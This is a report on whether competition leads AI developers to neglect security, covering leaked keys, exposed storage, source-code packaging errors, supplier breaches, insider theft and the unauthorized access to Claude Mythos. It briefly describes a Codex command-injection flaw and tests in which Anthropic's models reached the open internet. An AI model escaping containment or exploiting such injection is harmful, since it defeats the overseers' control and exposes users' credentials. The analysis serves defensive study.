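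Jo explains the result with a model in which browsers are free and n publishers compete for a fixed number of users. A share B of the users never switch. The others divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. If a publisher earns a per user and φ measures the cost of security, each publisher chooses a security level of

√((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

With no loyal users and a/φ set to 1, security falls from 0.5 with two browser publishers to 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight, because the same improvement wins fewer users when more browsers share them. A monopolist would choose zero security because it has no competitors to win users from. In this model, some competition therefore produces more security than none, but each publisher after the second lowers it.

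The browser study provides less evidence than its 586 cases might suggest. Three-quarters of the cases concern Internet Explorer. All the publishers faced the same number of competitors at any given time, so the study compares about 40 quarterly periods in one market. Jo allows for a steady trend over time, but another change during those years, such as in how Microsoft organised its patching, could have produced a five-day difference.

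The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured competition differently. Arora and colleagues counted companies that had the same flaw at the same time, which lets customers compare how quickly each one fixes it. Jo counted browsers in the market, most of which had different flaws. Adding a browser to the market divides up the users but doesn't make it easier to see which developers are slow to fix flaws.

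Visibility could also explain why hospitals look worse than the software companies that Arora and colleagues studied. A late patch can embarrass a company once the flaw is public, whereas nobody outside a hospital knows that it has postponed an upgrade. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* supports this explanation, since it found that publishing a flaw speeds up the patch. In Jo's data, patches came almost 50 days sooner when researchers disclosed the flaw on schedule, a much larger difference than one competitor made. Some of the 50-day difference may reflect reverse causation, because the researchers sometimes delayed disclosure when a patch was late.

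Patching speed also measures only how well companies repair a product after release. Competition might lead companies to release products with more flaws and then fix those flaws faster, as the "sell first, fix later" model predicts. And a patch helps only customers who install it. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used server software with severe vulnerabilities even though secure versions were available. Organisations outside the AI race therefore miss routine precautions too.

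### Whether customers and investors punish breaches

Competition can improve security only if companies lose business after a breach. In September 2014, Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain in the US, disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for a fall in sales at 302 of its stores over the 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles to the 114 that did not, where angry customers could not easily switch.

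They found no difference between the two groups of stores. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a fall of about 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The sales figures came from debit cards handled by one bank, and the comparison would miss any loss that was equally large in both groups. Still, customers who had a convenient alternative do not seem to have left in large numbers.

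Other customers have reacted more strongly. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025) reviews research on several industries. At one US department store, customers affected by a breach cut their spending by 30%, although loyal customers reacted less. In a survey of more than 2,600 people, however, only 11% said they had stopped dealing with a company after a breach. The review also covers Kwon and Johnson's work on more than 700 US hospitals, which found that breaches could substantially reduce admissions and outpatient visits in the long run, particularly in competitive markets.

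That last finding seems to conflict with Gaynor and colleagues' explanation. If patients leave after a breach when they have other hospitals to go to, hospitals in competitive markets should have more reason to protect data. Perhaps the loss comes too late to influence this year's budget, or managers underestimate it. Gaynor and colleagues themselves suggest that hospitals may be miscalculating the risk of a future breach.

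*Information security breaches and IT security investments* (Jeong, Lee and Lim, 2019) studied how share prices responded to 118 breaches and 98 announcements of security spending between 2010 and 2017. It used 180 days of earlier prices to estimate how each share normally moved with the market, then looked for unusual movements around the announcement. When a company suffered a breach, its competitors' shares tended to rise, presumably because investors expected them to gain customers.

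Competitors' shares also rose when a company announced that it would spend more on security. Jeong and colleagues think investors expected the spending to make the whole network safer. If so, each company has a reason to spend too little and leave some of the spending to others, because it pays the full cost of its own security while its competitors get part of the benefit. The first result, by contrast, gives companies a competitive reason to avoid breaches.

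A breach at one company can hurt or help its competitors. According to Abrardi and colleagues, Martin and colleagues found that minor breaches hurt competitors, because investors worry that those companies have the same weakness, while severe breaches help them. The cost to the breached company also varies a lot. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) estimated that the median cyber incident at a US-listed company reduced its market value by $123 million, but that incidents involving data breaches cost an average of $1.9 billion. It found no significant effect from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

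### Microsoft

Statistics rarely show why a company neglected security, but investigators have documented some of the reasons at Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They forged login credentials with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider pausing new features until security had improved substantially.

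Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had contributed to a major outage. It did not automate the process in time to retire the 2016 key, and the lack of this known safeguard helped the hackers. But the immediate reason for the lapse was fear of another outage rather than a rush to beat a competitor. The board's criticism of Microsoft's priorities is consistent with commercial pressure but does not prove that such pressure caused the lapse.

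The news organisation ProPublica provides more direct evidence about competition in *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says* (2024). Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in one of the company's login products. According to Harris, managers feared that Microsoft could lose government cloud contracts if it admitted the problem. He said they also objected to a temporary fix that would have made logging in less convenient while Microsoft was competing with Okta, a login software company. In the later SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers got in through another company's software and then used the weakness to reach further into some victims' systems.

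Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority, and that its assessment of the weakness had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already told staff to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities.

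If Harris is right about Microsoft's motives, this is a fairly clear case of competition delaying a safeguard, though the company disputes that it handled the warning badly. The case also shows a limit of measuring competition by market share, because Microsoft already dominated several markets and the pressure Harris described came from its desire to win a new one.

### How far this applies to AI developers

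Outsiders can't easily see how good an AI developer's security is, and the same is true of hospitals, so in this respect the hospital evidence is more relevant than the patching evidence. Competition should have a better effect on developers' security where outsiders can find a flaw, publish it and measure how long the repair takes, as they can with a chatbot's website or app.

AI developers also resemble companies in other industries that grow fast. They add staff, suppliers and computing clusters quickly, and the merging hospitals show that breaches can increase when an organisation attracts attention while changing its systems. But growth may also make security easier to afford. Mihet et al. (2024) studied US-listed companies from 2000 to 2022 and found that data risk slowed growth for the average company. Some AI-intensive companies that were highly exposed to the risk, however, developed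 protections that also helped them to innovate, because the same engineers worked on both. If frontier developers are like those companies, security work slows them down less than it seems to.

Having so few frontier AI developers mainly makes it harder to study how competition affects security. Many hospital markets have just as few competitors, but researchers can compare hundreds of those markets. Frontier developers compete in close to a single world market, so researchers have no less competitive market to compare it with. Jo had the same difficulty studying browsers, and frontier AI has a shorter history to study.

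Hospitals and AI developers also face different attackers. Among the hospitals in Clement's study whose mergers were still some way off, insider misconduct was about five times as likely as hacking to cause a breach. Hospital breaches are therefore better evidence of everyday carelessness than of how well an organization would resist a foreign intelligence service. Competition might lead an AI developer to neglect staff training, as it might a hospital, but a developer with excellent training could still be unable to stop an attack by a state.

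Customers are even less likely to punish a theft of model weights, which might not affect them at all. Home Depot does not seem to have lost many customers even after hackers stole their card numbers. Investors would probably care more, especially if the thief were a competitor that could sell the model, but they can react only if they learn about the theft.

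## Mistakes made while shipping products: exposed data, code and keys

Several AI developers have accidentally exposed confidential material to outsiders. These exposures are easier to study than most security failures because researchers or journalists often find them and publish the details.

Each release of an AI product gives staff more chances to make mistakes. They choose settings for new servers and storage, bundle code into packages for customers to download, and create digital keys that let one program log in to another. Staff check all this last, when the product already seems to work, and customers would not notice if the company skipped the checks, so this is the easiest step to shorten when a launch date is close.

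Frequent releases can raise the risk even if nobody shortens the work on each one. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, makes a serious packaging mistake in one release out of 1,000. Its chance of making at least one in a year is about 1.2% if it releases monthly, but 22% if it releases every working day, or about 250 times a year. Daily releases are usually smaller, so each may be less likely to contain a mistake, but the rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000 to bring the yearly chance back to 1.2%.

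Three ordinary controls would prevent many of these mistakes:

- Release review means checking what is in a package before publishing it. VentureBeat (2026) recommends that a person do this, and that the company's software also block any package of an unexpected size. The automatic check should take seconds. If the human review takes an hour, it costs 12 hours a year with monthly releases and 250 hours with daily ones.
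- Secret scanning means running a program that searches code for passwords and keys. The search is automatic, but someone has to deal with false alarms. If a key has already leaked, someone also has to replace it everywhere it is in use.
- Default-closed storage keeps files private until someone chooses to share them. It adds a small step each time staff publish something, and links that expire need renewing.

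These controls are cheap and hardly delay a launch, except for human review of very frequent releases. Even a manager with close rivals would rarely have reason to skip them after weighing the expense and delay against the benefits. So when a developer lacks one, inattention is a more likely explanation than a deliberate trade-off. Haste is one of many things that can cause inattention.

### A bug in ChatGPT

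On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to its cache, a temporary store that saves the server from searching the main database every time. Requests to the cache shared a pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request on that connection could then receive it, even if that request was for a different user.

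The flaw was in an open-source library, and it became serious at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, some users could also see another person's name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their credit card. This may have affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during that period, though OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached someone else. The company took ChatGPT offline and sent the library's maintainers a fix.

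OpenAI then added checks that data from the cache belonged to the user requesting it. Such checks would probably have prevented the exposure, but they may not have been standard practice at the time. OpenAI also made the cache more robust under extreme load, and said it could not have scaled ChatGPT without this kind of software. Fast growth may therefore have made the bug more harmful. But OpenAI described an ordinary programming accident and did not mention a deadline or a competitor.

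A later flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was more basic. According to VentureBeat, Codex inserted the names of code branches directly into commands that it ran, so an attacker could hide a command in a branch name and obtain a user's login token for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found the flaw, and OpenAI had fully fixed it by February 2026. Programmers have long known to clean up outside input before running it, but VentureBeat doesn't report why OpenAI had not done so.

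### Storage open to anyone

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub so that the public could download their image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of only the models. Wiz, which sells cloud-security tools, found 38 terabytes of private data there, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also let anyone change or delete files, so an intruder could have hidden malicious code in the models other people were downloading.

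The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051, perhaps because downloads had stopped working. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later, almost three years after the original mistake. Microsoft told The Record that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

Microsoft could have prevented the exposure by keeping public files in a separate account or limiting the link to those files. Its cloud service also had no central list of such links, so administrators could not easily notice this one. Wiz connected the incident with engineers racing to bring AI products to market, but the researchers created the link more than two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and they were giving models away. Extending a link by 30 years saves the trouble of renewing it, which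 suggests convenience rather than pressure from rivals.

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but this does not show when the database became accessible. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure, and Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January.

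DeepSeek was growing quickly when it left the database without a password, a basic safeguard. Wiz warned that companies adopting AI rapidly often overlook security, but it gave no evidence of why this database was open. DeepSeek's success also made the mistake more likely to be found. Wiz examined the company because its new model had attracted attention, and it found the database within minutes. A less famous company could have made the same mistake without anyone reporting it.

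*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in March 2026 outsiders could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system that Anthropic used to manage its website. They included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos and details of a private retreat for chief executives. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the files for Fortune, which alerted Anthropic on 26 March. The company blocked public access to them that day. It is not known how long the files had been accessible.

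Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration", meaning the settings of its website system. It said the files were early drafts unrelated to its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data, and that its AI tools had not caused the error. The exposure revealed commercial plans but did not give anyone access to Mythos itself.

Nolan lists similar mistakes at Apple, Google, Epic Games and Nintendo. In 2018, for example, Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Leaving a draft unprotected is therefore not unique to AI companies, and Anthropic didn't mention time pressure when it discussed this one. A launch was approaching, but that is true whenever a launch announcement leaks early, so it isn't evidence that the company was rushing.

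### Keys published on GitHub

Programmers often write digital keys into their code while testing it, then forget to remove them before publishing. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a member of technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in published code that gave access to at least 60 private models. Some were unreleased versions of xAI's Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. The key let outsiders use these models but, as far as is known, not copy their weights.

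GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for such keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told GitGuardian to submit the report through xAI's bug-bounty programme, which handles flaws that outsiders find. The code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Neither xAI nor the employee responded to KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

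The two-month delay in cancelling the key is more worrying than its original exposure. Cancelling a key is usually quick and does not hold up a model's release, so pressure to launch is a poor explanation for the delay. GitGuardian's warning to the employee may never have reached the security team. xAI could have found the key itself by scanning its staff's public code, but nobody has explained publicly why it did not.

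In July 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported another leaked xAI key, which gave access to at least 52 models. This time the leaker worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), not xAI. The key still worked after the code containing it was no longer on GitHub, which again suggests that xAI was slow to cancel leaked keys. The July article also called the first leaker a DOGE employee, contradicting the earlier report.

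Wiz tried to find out how common such leaks are. Its *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. Most scans search the code a company currently publishes. Wiz also searched old versions, deleted copies, automatic logs, and the personal accounts of employees and other contributors.

Wiz found verified secrets at 65% of the companies. At one company, which Wiz did not name, one key gave access to about 1,000 private models, and others exposed the training data for many of its models. Some companies, including the voice-software developer ElevenLabs, fixed their leaks promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or received no reply.

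The 65% figure is weak evidence that AI companies expose secrets more often than other software companies, because Wiz did not scan a matching group of those. Wiz also searched more places than ordinary scans do, so its figure can't be fairly compared with surveys that use them. In its earlier research on the subject, Wiz started by assuming that any company with enough code on GitHub has exposed secrets.

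A high percentage of companies can leak keys even if individual programmers are fairly careful. If each of a company's 200 programmers has a 0.5% chance of ever having leaked a key, and their mistakes are independent, the company has about a 63% chance of at least one leak. Larger companies would therefore be more likely to count toward the survey's total even if their staff were no more careless. However, Wiz found a leak at a company with no public code collections and only 14 members on GitHub, but none at a company with 60 collections and 28 members, and concluded that leaks are preventable.

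In SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025), Wiz says that rapid AI development "can easily outpace security controls". This is plausible, but Wiz did not measure how fast the companies were developing products or how close their rivals were. It also sells tools for finding leaks. A better test would apply the same scan to other software companies of similar age and size, and check whether the AI companies under the most competitive pressure leaked more than the rest.

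The unanswered warnings are stronger evidence of neglect than the leaks. Any programmer can publish a key by accident, but a company with no way to receive warnings has skipped a simple precaution. Many of the companies in the survey are young, though, and start-ups outside AI may be just as hard to reach.

### The Claude Code source

Anthropic's second lapse of March 2026 shows the clearest link between an exposure and shipping quickly. On 31 March, the company published an update to Claude Code, a program that lets its models write and edit software on a customer's computer. The update contained an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of the program's full source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the archive held about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files.

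Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed within hours that an update to Anthropic's Claude Code included a file exposing its source code. Anthropic withdrew the update, but people had already copied the code and were discussing it on GitHub. One post linking to the code received more than 30 million views, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). The code did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. It did reveal unreleased features and the instructions that guide the model's work, which competitors could use to improve their own products.

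VentureBeat traced the mistake to one missing line in a file that lists what to leave out of a package, and reported that nobody reviewed the finished package before publication. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had prior warning. By the standard used here, the missing check was a known safeguard.

In its official statement, Anthropic called the mistake a packaging issue "caused by human error, not a security breach", while Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the process rather than any individual. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* reports that Cherny said the team had since improved its automation.

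In an interview included in NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*, Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, attributed the leak to process errors and called them "part of the incredibly rapid release cycle that we've had around Claude Code". Executives rarely volunteer explanations that reflect badly on how their company works, so his account is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

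Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, went further and suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). The denial is compatible with VentureBeat's account, in which there was no check for staff to bypass. If both are right, the failure was in the design of the release process, and nobody necessarily broke the rules to meet a deadline.

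Smith's remark also doesn't explain why the releases were so rapid. Competition is a likely reason. By February 2026 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and it mattered to Anthropic's plan to go public. But a team can also release often to fix bugs quickly or try out new features. Cherny's remedy was better automation, which would let Anthropic keep up the pace. A slower team with the same manual process would still have made such mistakes eventually, but less often.

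In late 2025, Apple left debugging files active in its redesigned App Store website, which let visitors read the site's code. Nolan's earlier article mentions this among similar slips at other companies. Apple's case shows that a large, established company outside the contest to release coding tools can make almost the same mistake.

Competition also gave Anthropic a reason to prevent the leak, since having rivals with similar products made its code more valuable to others. Even so, the company repeated its 2025 mistake. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), US congressman Josh Gottheimer demanded that the company improve its security. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort within days, although it gave broader reasons for doing so.

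### How the cases answer the three questions

| Case | How long the exposure lasted | Was a known safeguard missing or late? | Was time or competition the reason? | Did the gap contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, 2023 | About nine hours for payment details | Unclear | Unknown | Probably |
| Microsoft's storage link, 2020–2023 | Almost three years | Yes, a link limited to public files | Unknown, but rivalry over chatbots is unlikely | Yes |
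| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Unknown | Yes, a password | Unknown | Yes |
| xAI employee's key, 2025 | At least two months | Yes, cancelling the key after a warning | Unknown | Yes, it prolonged the exposure |
| Claude Mythos draft, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, storage that is private by default | Unknown; Anthropic cited human error | Yes |
| Claude Code source, 2026 | Hours before withdrawal, but copies remain | Yes, a check of the finished package | Partly; an executive cited rapid releases | Yes |

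"Unknown" is the right answer in most rows because the companies described what went wrong but not why the safeguard was missing. "Human error" doesn't show whether competition contributed, since an engineer can forget a setting with or without a deadline.

The timing of the exposures does little to show whether competition contributed to them. Anthropic's two lapses came five days apart, while the company was preparing to release Mythos, but AI developers now release models so often that many lapses will fall shortly before a launch by chance. If a developer released a major model every two months, nearly half of all days would be within four weeks of the next release. Six cases at five companies are too few to show that exposures cluster before launches more than chance would produce, especially since the start dates of two are unknown.

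## Breaches through suppliers, contractors and employees

A developer can prevent most accidental exposures by checking its own work more carefully. It has less control over the outside companies that handle its data, or over employees who deliberately misuse their access. A fast-growing developer quickly takes on more of these companies and more employees.

An AI developer pays contractors to write and grade training examples, and their instructions can reveal what its next model should be able to do. Its programmers build on open-source packages that thousands of other companies use, and its office staff connect outside tools for sales, hiring and meetings to internal systems. It also lets outside evaluators test unreleased models, and some suppliers build the tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the four tests in which Anthropic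 found its models had reached the open internet all came from one outside partner.

New employees need access too. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that the company had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year. Researchers often need especially broad permissions, because one experiment may use several models and datasets.

### Why suppliers are hard to control

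A developer can choose what to send a contractor and write security terms into the contract. But it usually can't see the contractor's internal logs, update the contractor's software or stop a contractor's employee from sharing a password. The contractor also has its own suppliers, which the developer may never have heard of.

Suppose Larkfield has a 5% yearly chance of a direct breach and 30 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach that exposes Larkfield's data. Its total chance of at least one breach is about 30%. Cutting its own 5% to 1% would lower the total only to 27%, while dropping half of its suppliers would lower it to 18%. A direct breach would usually do more damage, so improving its own defences could be the better choice. But Larkfield could spend heavily on those defences and suffer breaches almost as often as before.

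A test of Anthropic's defences in October 2026 allows a rough comparison between attacking a developer's own software and going through its suppliers. Cathedral, a new security start-up, said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

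Anthropic said Cathedral had reached some sales, human-resources and IT systems but no model weights, source code or customer conversations. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding flaws, although Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that nobody has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws.

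Both sides have an interest in how these events are described. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. But if Anthropic's account of the failed attempts is right, its suppliers were a much easier way in than its own software, even after it began a company-wide security effort in April.

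Anthropic noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought outside software was a hard problem for companies in general but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to a Chinese summary, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026).

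### From Mercor to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, a breach at one of Anthropic's contractors helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations, to give defenders a head start over attackers. A small group began using it without permission the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

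The chain of events had begun about two weeks earlier with LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to AI services. TeamPCP, a hacking group, had stolen credentials in an attack on a security scanner called Trivy and used them to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing code that collected other people's credentials. VentureBeat reported that the two versions were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the roughly 40 minutes they were available.

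Mercor, a three-year-old start-up worth $10 billion, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack. It recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, while Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

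The group that reached Mythos needed only a small detail from this breach, the format Anthropic had used for the online locations of other models. Its members guessed Mythos's location from that format. They use a private channel on the chat service Discord to look for information about unreleased models. This account comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report at length.

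The Mercor data showed the group where to look for the restricted model, but knowing a model's location should not be enough to use it. The group apparently got in because the same person already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* oversimplifies by attributing the breach at Anthropic to the one at Mercor. The leaked data would probably have been of little use without the contractor's permission. The group might also have found the location without Mercor's data, because it ran automated searches for details that developers had left on public websites.

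The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April. Its members built simple websites and avoided hacking-related requests so that Anthropic would not notice them. The unnamed person said they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's systems or affected Anthropic's own. There is no sign that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

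Security teams commonly limit each user's permissions to particular systems, so that guessing a system's location doesn't give access to it. That safeguard was probably missing here. If a contractor could use existing permissions to open a model meant for about 50 organisations, either Anthropic or its supplier had set those permissions too broadly.

It is less clear that competition was the reason. Anthropic was holding back a model it could have sold widely, and developers use outside evaluators partly to make their models safer, so some of the extra access may have come from a safety precaution. Staff may have set up the permissions in a hurry before the announcement, but no public evidence shows this.

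David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes him as saying that each added partner made a leak more likely. That is plausible in general, but this group seems to have got in through an evaluation contractor, so having fewer partners might not have kept the group out.

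### Other supplier breaches

In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure how people used its API website. The data included API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that the intruder had not obtained chats, passwords, keys or payment details. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. OpenAI could have limited the damage by sending Mixpanel less personal information, since a company can count page visits without knowing visitors' names.

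Another attack reached OpenAI in May 2026 through TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building websites. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of its packages in six minutes. The malicious code infected two OpenAI employees' computers, and the attackers stole credentials from the company's internal code repositories. After an earlier attack through a different package, OpenAI had started introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but these two computers did not have them yet.

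By OpenAI's own account, a known safeguard would have prevented the breach but was late. The company did not say whether competition caused the delay. Large companies often change such settings in stages, because a mistake could stop everyone from working. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI had launched a cybersecurity initiative the day before the attack, but this doesn't show that the launch took staff away from the new settings.

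Haste is more clearly connected to the habit of installing new packages immediately. A security company detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM were gone within hours. A company that waited a day before installing any new version would probably have avoided both. VentureBeat recommends such a waiting period. Its main drawback is that security fixes also arrive a day late unless someone makes an exception for them. Even a developer with close rivals could easily wait a day, but programmers may not think of installing an update as a security decision.

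Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, criminals used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In the second, intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. They obtained internal data, billing information and datasets, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

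One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion used Fireworks to run AI models in its product and to classify how its customers used AI. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks warned that intruders might have accessed the data of Notion's customers. If they did so in the second breach, an attack on Fireworks' cloud provider affected people who may never have heard of either company.

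The first breach also affected some customers' "incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). It is unclear whether these included usable weights, and Fireworks is not a frontier developer. But the incident suggests that a company's models may be at risk wherever it trains or runs them, even if it protects its own offices and computers well.

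Business customers reacted to these breaches much more strongly than Home Depot's shoppers did to its breach. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, Notion disconnected Fireworks, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI and Anthropic also investigated the Mercor breach, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Suppliers to AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid breaches that their customers will hear about. Investors seem to have been more forgiving. They had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, and in November the company was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

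### Sharing weights with outsiders

Meta lost control of model weights in 2023 after sharing them with researchers. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise the lack of safeguards.

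Nobody had to break into Meta's systems to leak LLaMA, which may be why Bengio and colleagues could still report no confirmed theft of a model's weights. Meta could have let outsiders use the model without giving them the weights, as OpenAI already did with its own models. But researchers can do more with a model when they have its weights, and Meta wanted them to study LLaMA. It released the weights of the next version far more openly that July, so it evidently didn't consider secrecy essential. The leak is therefore good evidence that sharing weights is hard to reverse, but it gives little reason to think competitive pressure made Meta neglect security.

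The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model.

### Employees who take secrets

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee took place at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, an engineer who was starting a company in China, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. The material described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google used to train and run large AI models. According to the indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting text into a notes app on a work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

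Google had systems to detect such copying, so it did not simply neglect security, but those systems had a gap if they missed almost a year of it. Ding started copying about six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the race that followed cannot explain why the gap existed.

Competition between developers plays a larger part in xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. In August 2025, xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor, but the order was not a finding that the allegations were true. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself,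 but allowed xAI to file a new one.

If xAI is right about Li, competition made theft more likely but didn't necessarily make xAI careless. Rivals offer engineers well-paid jobs, and the files an engineer could take are most useful to a company building the same product. A developer with such rivals needs better security to stay as safe as it was before.

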